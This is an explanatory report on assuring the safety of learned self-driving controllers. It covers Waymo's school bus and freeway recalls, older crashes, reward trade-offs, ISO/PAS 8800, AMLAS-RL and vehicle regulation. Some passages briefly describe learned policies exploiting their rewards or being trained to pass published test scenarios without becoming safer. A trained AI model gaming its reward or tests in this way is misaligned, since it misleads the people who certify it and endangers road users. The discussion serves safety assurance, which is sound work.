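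Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is unusually specific about how one goal overrode another:

1. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.
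3. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, past the flashing lights and the stop arm.

The feature was meant to help other vehicles make progress, but it moved the car out of the way when the car should have waited. Before the August release, the feature had caused no known problem of this kind, so evidence from the older software didn't carry over to the new version. In rulebook terms, Waymo restored the right order between two rules, so the corrected software no longer ranks getting out of the way above waiting for the bus. The recall report doesn't mention the validation layer, which checks paths against traffic law, so it doesn't explain why that layer didn't stop the cars.

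Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions from this fault. The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. If each illegal pass had a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a child, 19 passes would end without an injury 99.8% of the time, yet few parents would accept that risk. Regulators therefore act on violations without waiting for the crash rate to rise.

Human drivers break the same law, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one example, from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and four other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about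 whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while children were boarding. A sixth vehicle followed it.

On this occasion, the car had behaved more cautiously than the drivers around it until a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Correcting the priority between two rules could not have prevented that mistake. A car could stay stopped while it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says, but then a false detection could leave it stuck in the road.

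In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

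If the cars did improve in March, the December recall had fixed only part of the problem. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and police can cite only the violations they learn about. Waymo would make a stronger case by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many they passed. NHTSA has already asked Waymo how many each vehicle met.

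### Closed roadworks and flooded lanes

A second set of incidents happened on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and into an active construction area. Waymo restricted its freeway driving the next day, and in June it recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles.

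Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the roadworks, or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. In the second case, the car would have given too much weight to one danger and too little to another, and progress would have played no part, unlike in the school bus fault. A system that mainly tries to stay clear of other vehicles may treat an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest place on a busy freeway. A heavier penalty for collisions with other vehicles could make this behaviour more likely, unless the training also included workers and machinery behind the cones.

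The corrected software recognises roadworks better, ranks them higher among freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

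On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the DMV called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest ones came after Waymo had taken corrective action. The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended passenger trips on freeways in every other market where it offered them, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

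The freeway ban is compatible with the low crash rate because a fleet can crash less than human drivers on average and still behave unacceptably on one kind of road. In effect, the DMV set a separate limit for freeways. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman welcomed the "firm hand". Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the data still show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that the vehicles often can't understand context.

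In May 2026, flooding led to another recall. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a lane with possibly impassable water might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had already detected the water, so better detection alone would not have been enough. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, while driving into deep water risks losing control of the car.

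### Two older crashes

The conflict between progress and caution predates the current learned controllers. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian, a death that Coren (2018) mentions in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. When it detected that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden, needless braking. Designers of safety layers face the same trade-off between needless and late braking.

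In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, because it had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and dragged her about 6 metres. Clearing the lane is usually sensible after a minor collision, but here staying still would have been far safer, and the taxi's software had not recognised that she was under the car. Cruise recalled the software and changed how its cars respond after a collision.

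There is no public evidence that reinforcement learning played a part in either crash. Hand-written software can make the wrong trade-off too, and a system trained with a well-designed reward could repeat Cruise's mistake if its sensors missed a person under the car.

### Tracing an incident to a reward

When a recall report describes a car as "prioritizing" one thing over another, engineers may have written that priority as a rule, or the car may have learned it from the weights in a reward function or from recordings of human drivers. The priorities may also be correct, but a faulty prediction may have led the car to apply them to a situation that doesn't exist. The school bus report identifies a change in prediction but doesn't explain whether the feature that made the cars move was written by engineers or learned. Neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes its reward function, so outsiders can't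 connect any of these incidents to one.

When a vehicle balances progress and caution badly, the repair depends on the cause. If a written rule sets the priority, engineers can edit the rule directly and test that the new order holds. If the priority comes from a reward, they have to change a weight, retrain the policy and check that nothing else got worse. If the prediction is at fault, changing the rule or the reward could hide the problem without solving it.

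To identify the source, an investigator would need the reward function for each software release, including the weights, the discount factor and the events that end a training drive. The investigator would also need the car's records of its predictions, the paths it evaluated and any paths the validation layer rejected.

Engineers could then test whether the reward was responsible by training two sets of policies that differ in one reward term, such as the penalty for blocking other vehicles, and running both through a reconstruction of the incident. If the policies with the smaller penalty usually wait for the bus and the others usually don't, that term is a likely cause. Each set would need several policies because policies can differ by chance from one training run to the next.

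Regulators can already demand much of this material. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and an explanation of the decision that led to the violation. It also asked for every related design change since March 2020 and the reason for it. NHTSA did not mention training rewards, although a changed reward would count as a design change if it affected how the cars behave around school buses. Companies may reasonably want to keep their reward designs secret from competitors, but an outside auditor could run the controlled test under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the result.

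## What safety standards ask of a learned driving controller

Safety standards set out how a developer should look for flaws, such as a badly weighted reward, before release. Engineers from industry, testing bodies and universities write the standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Of the six documents that matter most for a learned controller, four come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), one from the American safety organisation UL, and one from the engineers' association IEEE.

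| Document | Subject | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | 2018, new edition in preparation |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | First edition December 2024, due for revision |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems as a whole | 2025 |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | Third edition 2023 |
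| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about other road users | 2022 |

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are full International Standards. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification and ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification. ISO can publish these two types of document with less agreement among its members. A company that claims conformity with a document has to meet its requirements, which are usually marked by "shall". Notes, examples and informative annexes are only guidance. For example, ISO 21448 deals with machine learning in an annex, according to Simkin's (2023) overview in *AI and Functional Safety*.

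The left turn across oncoming traffic shows what each document covers. With the earlier penalties of 0.002 per second of delay and 20 for a crash, the policy learns to take a risky small gap instead of waiting 20 seconds for a large one. The cameras detect the oncoming car, and the computer and brakes work perfectly.

### Why ISO 26262 misses the hazard

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor that loses power or a bug that makes software depart from its specification. Developers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one in three ways:

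- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive)
- exposure, or how likely the car is to be in that situation, from E1 to E4
- controllability, or how hard it is for someone to prevent the harm, from C0 to C3

A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with higher levels requiring stricter development and testing. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table, in which the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, the event gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

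A side-on crash at a junction can kill (S3), a car in town often turns left across traffic (E4), and a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to prevent the crash (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. The C3 rating is a cautious choice rather than a measurement. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver and can't apply directly to a driverless car.

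At ASIL D, the developer must guard very thoroughly against faults that could make the car pull out, such as a corrupted steering command. But the policy with the low collision penalty has no such fault. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. They explain that ISO 26262 assumes the functional specification is safe and covers only departures from it. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed isn't a malfunction, so the analysis doesn't cover it. Likewise, taking a small gap isn't a malfunction if nobody has specified how large a gap must be.

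A developer could specify that the car must never turn when an oncoming vehicle would reach the junction within six seconds. The risky turn would then count as a malfunction, but the developer would have to eliminate it completely. Werling and colleagues consider this requirement the standard's most serious limitation for automated driving. Engineers must resolve every error they identify, but a perception system tested for long enough will always miss some pedestrians. A neural network that must keep a six-second gap poses the same problem.

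### How ISO 21448 would classify it

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are limitations that make a system unsafe even though nothing in it has broken. An insufficiency can be in the system's technical performance or in its specification (Skoglund, Warg et al., *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). It leads to hazardous behaviour only under certain triggering conditions.

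The risky left turn is best classed as an insufficiency of specification. The reward helps specify the policy's behaviour, and it penalises a crash no more heavily than 10,000 seconds of delay, which is less than three hours. The triggering condition is a small gap in traffic with no large one coming soon. If the reward were sound but the car misjudged the speed of oncoming vehicles, the car would have a performance insufficiency, and a higher collision penalty might not help.

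ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. Until someone tests the car in a long stream of traffic, the left turn is an unknown unsafe scenario. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe the clauses that deal with such scenarios. For the left turn, the work would look like this:

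1. Identify the triggering conditions, here the gap, the expected wait and the speed of oncoming traffic.
2. Reduce the risk, for example by raising the collision penalty, adding a checker or removing unprotected left turns from the operational design domain.
3. Plan and carry out tests of the known unsafe scenarios.
4. Search for unknown ones, for example with randomised simulations.

The developer must also monitor the cars after release and repeat the work when they reveal a new problem.

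Because the crash could injure someone and nobody can easily prevent it, the developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for deciding whether it is. One requires the new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and another requires its safety benefits to outweigh any new risks.

The developer then needs a number to test against. Suppose the criterion allows one left-turn crash per 10 million km, and the car makes an unprotected left turn every 5 km. The limit is therefore one crash per 2 million turns. If a policy takes a gap with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash on 1% of its turns, it would crash about once in 100,000 turns, 20 times the allowed rate. Tests with realistic traffic could therefore expose the bad reward function even if the testers never saw it.

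ISO 21448 can also cover driver assistance hazards that ISO 26262 rates as minor. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a hands-off driving feature that switches on by mistake on a road near a motorway. Under ISO 26262, they rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 6, so it gets no ASIL. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings call for an assessment of the remaining risk.

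For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests dividing the crash limit for the whole vehicle into requirements for each component, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do so. A developer can't work out from a limit of one crash in 2 million turns how many errors to allow the cameras and how many to allow the policy.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires for the left turn

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from errors or inadequate outputs of AI elements. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover specific methods in detail. Developers use it together with the other two standards. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still applies to the vehicle function as a whole and to conventional software.

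Developers start by deriving requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues do this for a module that determines whether the car is on a road where it is allowed to drive itself. The module must be right at least 99% of the time, and if its confidence drops below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. For the left turn, a requirement could be that the policy proposes entering a gap of under six seconds in fewer than one in a million test scenarios, however long it would have to wait for a larger gap. Without the condition about the wait, a policy could meet the requirement in tests with light traffic but propose entering short gaps too often at rush hour.

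According to the safety consultancy exida (2025), the specification requires developers to identify insufficiencies in the data, set requirements for the dataset, analyse its effect on safety and verify it. The consultancy adds that it can be unclear how to meet these requirements. It is even less clear for reinforcement learning, because the policy generates its own data by driving in a simulator. The developer would need to show that the simulated traffic includes long queues, speeding cars and drivers who don't brake for a turning vehicle.

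The specification covers virtual and physical tests of the AI component alone and of the system that contains it. Hodge and colleagues add that it requires synthetic edge cases, which are rare scenarios that engineers generate to find gaps in the data and the model. For the left turn, engineers could vary the size of the gap, the expected wait and the weather to find the point at which the policy stops waiting. If that point moves when they lengthen the queue of oncoming cars, the policy is giving up safety to save time.

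After release, the developer has to collect field data, evaluate the risk and periodically re-evaluate the argument that the system is safe. A useful measure for the left turn would be how often oncoming vehicles brake hard after the car pulls out, because hard braking is far more common than a crash.

Hodge and colleagues point out that the specification sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, so two developers could meet the same requirement with very different evidence. Official examples offer limited help with a driving policy. The British standards body BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification to object detection. DIN, the German standards body, lists two further technical reports on which work began in June 2026: *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road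 vehicle AI safety*. In February 2026, ISO marked the 2024 edition for revision. It is also preparing a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose first part covers definitions and concepts.

### Reinforcement learning, rewards and later updates

The accounts of these standards cited here describe no requirement on how to design or check a driving reward. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, although ISO 21448 has an annex on machine learning.

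ISO/PAS 8800 mainly suits kinds of learning other than reinforcement learning. ISO's published contents list includes a detailed section on requirements for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the specification's data clause as applying to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, and do not mention reinforcement learning. A team that trains a policy by trial and error can still use the specification, but has to work out for itself what counts as a dataset.

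ISO/PAS 8800 mentions rewards briefly. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) studied the use of large language models to control cars. They found "reward modelling" among the methods the specification suggests for value alignment, which means making a system's behaviour fit human values and intentions. The specification covers value alignment in only a few short sections.

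Feakins and colleagues connect reward modelling with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and a second network learns to predict their ratings. Developers could adapt this to driving by asking people to compare recordings of left turns. But people who watch a successful turn through a small gap can't tell whether such a turn would end in a crash once in a thousand attempts or once in a million, so developers would still need to check the collision penalty.

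ISO/PAS 8800 is stricter about learning after release. Abbaspour and colleagues report that a developer must have any modified AI system re-approved before it returns to operation. This is consistent with how Waymo and Tesla describe their updates, in which they train the system away from the vehicles and release a new version to the whole fleet. A policy that adjusted itself in live traffic would need re-approval after every adjustment, so it is hard to see how it could comply.

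### Whether the standards define safety for a reward

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues claimed that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines safety in a way that designers can use in a reward function. They consider such a definition essential for training safe agents.

The claim is correct if it refers to a score for each step of a drive. Werling and colleagues give the usual definition of safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". This definition describes a whole system, and what counts as unreasonable depends on what society accepts. The severity classes rank a fatal crash above a bruise, but they don't specify whether the fatal crash should subtract ten times or ten million times as much from the reward.

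The acceptance criterion that developers set under ISO 21448 can serve directly as the limit d in a constrained Markov decision process. If it allows one crash of any kind per 10 million km, then d is one in a million for a 10 km trip. The standard doesn't set this criterion's value, and crashes this rare are very hard to train on, but the designers would at least be training towards the figure they later have to demonstrate.

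IEEE 2846 is closer to something a reward could score at each step. Shinde and colleagues describe it as formalising the assumptions that safety models make about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. For the left turn, these include how fast an oncoming car might approach and whether it might accelerate. With these values, a distance formula such as the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives a minimum gap, and the reward can penalise the policy for entering a smaller one. Abouelazm and colleagues later built a similar penalty. Designers would still have to decide how heavily to weigh the penalty against delay.

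A standard reward formula could also do harm, because every policy trained on it could learn to exploit the same loopholes. Standards that set limits on the finished car's behaviour avoid this problem and leave designers free to improve their rewards.

### The safety case for a learned policy

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard UL 4600 requires one for autonomous products but doesn't prescribe the technology or the development method. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, the standard explicitly covers problems of neural networks, such as inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims.

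ISO/TS 5083 provides an overall framework for the safety argument for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, describe how it builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The specification treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation.

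Developers can be tempted to collect only evidence that supports their case. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues therefore use Assurance 2.0, a method that requires developers to record "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be wrong. They must then refute each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. A safety case for the left turn might include these entries:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
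|---|---|---|
| A six-second gap is large enough | Distance calculations and measured traffic speeds | Drivers on some roads go much faster |
| The policy waits for that gap even in heavy traffic | Simulated turns with every length of queue | Simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones |
| The developer would notice a problem after release | Records of hard braking by oncoming vehicles | The car's sensors often lose sight of those vehicles |
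| The evidence applies to the current software | Reward settings and test results for each release | Engineers changed the delay penalty after the tests |

The reward matters most for the last entry. If the designers doubled the delay penalty to make the car more assertive, the earlier left-turn tests would provide little evidence about the new policy.

### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning component. It was designed for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, which is a research proposal rather than a standard.

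They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The route has eight unsafe zones, which could damage the cargo, and one obstacle, all in random positions.

1. Safety scoping. The team decides which safety requirements the policy has to meet. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.
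2. Safety requirements. The team translates these into requirements for the policy. Here they stay the same because the policy controls the whole vehicle. The team warns the engineers that the limits on collisions and unsafe zones conflict with reaching the goal.
3. Data management. There is no fixed dataset, so the team checks whether the simulator is accurate and covers the situations the vehicle will meet. The developers plan the training and their own tests. An independent team plans further tests that the developers don't get to see.
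4. Model learning. The developers choose a reward and an actor-critic algorithm, and record both in a log. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal. It loses 0.1 per step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers test the policy on 1,000 random missions.
5. Verification. The independent team runs 500 random missions and another 250 that start 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 missions to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour, and checks the requirements on that model with software.
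6. Deployment. Engineers test the policy as part of the complete system and record the sequence of actions that leads to each failure. They also look for ways in which the policy exploits its reward. For example, it might always drive in reverse, which could damage the cargo.

| Test | Reached the goal (at least 60%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | Collided (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
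| Developers' own test | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Probability model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy seemed to meet every requirement until the independent team started it near the obstacle, where it failed two. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to stage 3, so they describe the deployment stage only in outline. The example is a good argument for targeted tests by people who did not train the policy. A team checking the left turn could start each test at a junction where no large gap will appear for several minutes.

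Imrie and colleagues are too quick to accept the results of the random missions. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but they report only averages. An average of 16 steps can include many missions above 20. The success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%.

The published formulas also contain two mistakes. The reward adds the penalties for collisions and unsafe zones instead of subtracting them, and the formulas for the probability model swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that the software was correct. If a real car's software contained the first mistake, it would reward the controller for crashing, which is a good reason for someone outside the development team to check the reward log.

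All of this evidence comes from simulation, and Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues say that the original AMLAS relies heavily on manual work and doesn't fully address systems that keep learning while they operate.

### Whether a good process can assure an unreadable policy

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to wait for a six-second gap to the lines of code that carry it out, but a neural network has no such lines. Skoglund and colleagues write that for most AI systems, engineers can't determine whether the model meets its safety requirements by inspecting it or using formal methods. Researchers disagree about how far a careful development process can make up for this.

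Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues say that it is difficult to rely on standards alone for an end-to-end AI system because the technology is new and lacks validated standards. Werling and colleagues go further, arguing that existing standards can't by themselves validate any system at Level 3 or above. In their view, ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't solve the problem, since developers can apply it only after they have derived requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's crash limit. A company could produce every document the standards require and still release a car that pulls into small gaps in traffic.

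The best argument for process standards is that they don't depend on reading the code. They require a developer to look for hazards, set measurable limits, test against them and monitor the result. A developer can do all of this with a neural network. For BMW's system, which regulators approved, Werling and colleagues kept this structure and added statistical methods where they found the standards too vague.

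One of their examples shows how much this can achieve. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect her. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that the car doesn't brake is

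p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 90,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a single failure to support the same estimate.

The calculation works because engineers know how the three parts combine. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands has no separate parts to test this way. BMW's system also has an easier task because it drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and never has to turn across oncoming traffic.

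The critics are therefore right that following a process doesn't show that a learned policy is safe. But a process makes it more likely that someone will think to test what the car does when a safe gap never comes, and the policy's behaviour in that test is evidence about its safety.

### Which view of damage avoidance the standards favour

None of the sources cited here describes a standard that requires a penalty, a constraint or a safety layer. In practice, ISO 26262 makes a safety layer attractive because developers can assign the strictest requirements to a simple monitor instead of a neural network. Skoglund and colleagues recommend this arrangement, which they call a safety cage. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the same idea to FAME, a monitor that detects when an AI component has failed without warning and puts the system into a safe state.

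ISO 21448 is closer to the constraint view, because a quantitative acceptance criterion limits how often the finished vehicle may cause harm, however much time it saves. But the standard also includes the principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. Hodge and colleagues explain that this means reducing risk until any further reduction would cost far more than the safety benefit is worth. That comparison assigns a value to avoiding harm, even if nobody writes it into the reward. The principle also gives developers a reason to make the car safer than the limit requires, which a constraint alone doesn't.

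A monitor can take over all the safety requirements only if it can catch every dangerous failure. Skoglund and colleagues warn that otherwise the complex component must still meet some of them. Werling and colleagues describe a driver assistance system in which a simple monitor is enough. The monitor limits how sharply the car can steer, and the driver corrects any gentler drift out of the lane.

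The left turn is much harder to monitor. Once the car is in the oncoming lane, stopping may be the worst thing it can do, so the monitor has to reject an unsafe turn before it begins. It must therefore detect oncoming vehicles and predict when they will arrive, and a monitor that can do this reliably is no longer simple. It would probably need its own neural network, which would have to meet the same requirements as the policy it checks.

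## What regulators require of a learned driver

Industry standards are voluntary, but a company has to obey the law to sell a car or run a driverless taxi. Vehicle law developed around hardware that an inspector can test, such as brakes and headlamps, while separate laws dealt with drivers. A learned policy does the driver's job but comes as part of the vehicle, so it does not fit neatly into either set of laws.

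### Approval before sale and self-certification

Europe and Japan use type approval, in which a government authority examines a sample vehicle and the manufacturer's documents before the manufacturer can sell identical vehicles. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks compliance and investigates defects afterwards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out that these standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems, so it is mostly the states that govern how such vehicles operate.

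The policy in the earlier example takes a dangerously small gap on 1% of its left turns and crashes on 1 in 1,000 of those turns. An approval authority that watches 1,000 left turns would see about ten of these gaps but have only a 1% chance of seeing a crash. It could refuse approval because of the gaps if it tested in heavy traffic and measured them.

Under self-certification, nobody outside the company has to review the learned driver before release. Once 1,000 cars each make 20 such turns a day, one of them crashes about every five days. NHTSA would soon have a pattern of crashes to investigate, but people would already have been hit.

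Both systems can miss rare failures. An authority can't test for a hazard that nobody has thought of, and enforcement depends on someone noticing the problem, as the media did with Waymo's school bus fault.

### The United Nations regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is the version for countries that use type approval. It covers systems at Level 3 and above. Level 3 systems let the driver look away but may prompt them to take over.

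The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives them six months to do so.

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. The manufacturer has to provide four kinds of evidence:

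- a safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and controlling risks
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case
- monitoring and reports after release

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents. This approach suits learned policies, because a developer could train a policy on published test scenarios until it passed them all without making it safer in other situations. But the approach depends on officials who can find the weak points in a safety case. In September 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in the regulation that have no specific provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

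Monitoring could reveal a risky policy before it causes many crashes. In October, the European Commission presented a test of warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

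Crashes are so rare that most alarms from such a measure would be false. It would work better for comparing two software versions over millions of kilometres than for judging a single moment.

### End-to-end networks and retraining

The UN groups are still discussing whether networks that handle the whole driving task need separate rules. Japan raised the issue in October 2026. It noted that such networks respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that their decisions are hard to interpret, reproduce and trace after a crash.

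According to a later summary on GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies that replied to Japan broadly agreed that Regulation 185 already applies to these systems and that the systems shouldn't be treated as a special case. They also recognised the importance of explaining decisions and finding the root cause of an incident. Japan now wants to discuss whether to amend the regulation or its guidance. A serious duty to find root causes would probably include examining the reward function.

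According to another document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining in a regulated safety system creates a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate again and release as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates.

The Netherlands has proposed a lighter approach, in which authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that model updates wouldn't need re-approval. Full re-approval would leave known faults on the road longer while companies waited. But if authorities check only the process, a company could double the penalty for delay in training and send the updated model to its whole fleet without any outsider testing how the change affects driving, such as how the cars turn left.

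A compromise would be to require re-approval only when an update changes behaviour by more than a set amount in agreed tests. The UN plans to work on thresholds for updates in its second phase, with draft proposals due by January 2029.

### European and British law

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its introduction, the manufacturer must demonstrate in its documents that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its life. The regulation also requires a safety management system and sets out how authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept.

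Unusually, it suggests a numerical limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The limit is only indicative, and it is a hundred times less strict than the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set at Mobileye. Even so, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars running 20 hours a day would need about four years, so no company can show this by road testing before approval.

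The EU's AI Act has little direct effect on driving policies. It sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, but leaves vehicles to type-approval law. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so they affect driving policies only if those rules change.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself "safely" and "legally" before the government authorises it as self-driving. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which is close to a chance constraint, although the Act gives no figure. Ministers must also write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives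 itself. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

### The United States and China

American federal law aims to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of crashes. A manufacturer must recall a vehicle with a safety defect even if the vehicle meets every equipment standard. This duty lets NHTSA act on driving behaviour.

Federal policy on automated driving otherwise consists largely of voluntary guidance. NHTSA began updating this guidance in July 2026 and is accepting comments until July 2027. The agency's proposed topics include safety cases, roadworks and monitoring after release.

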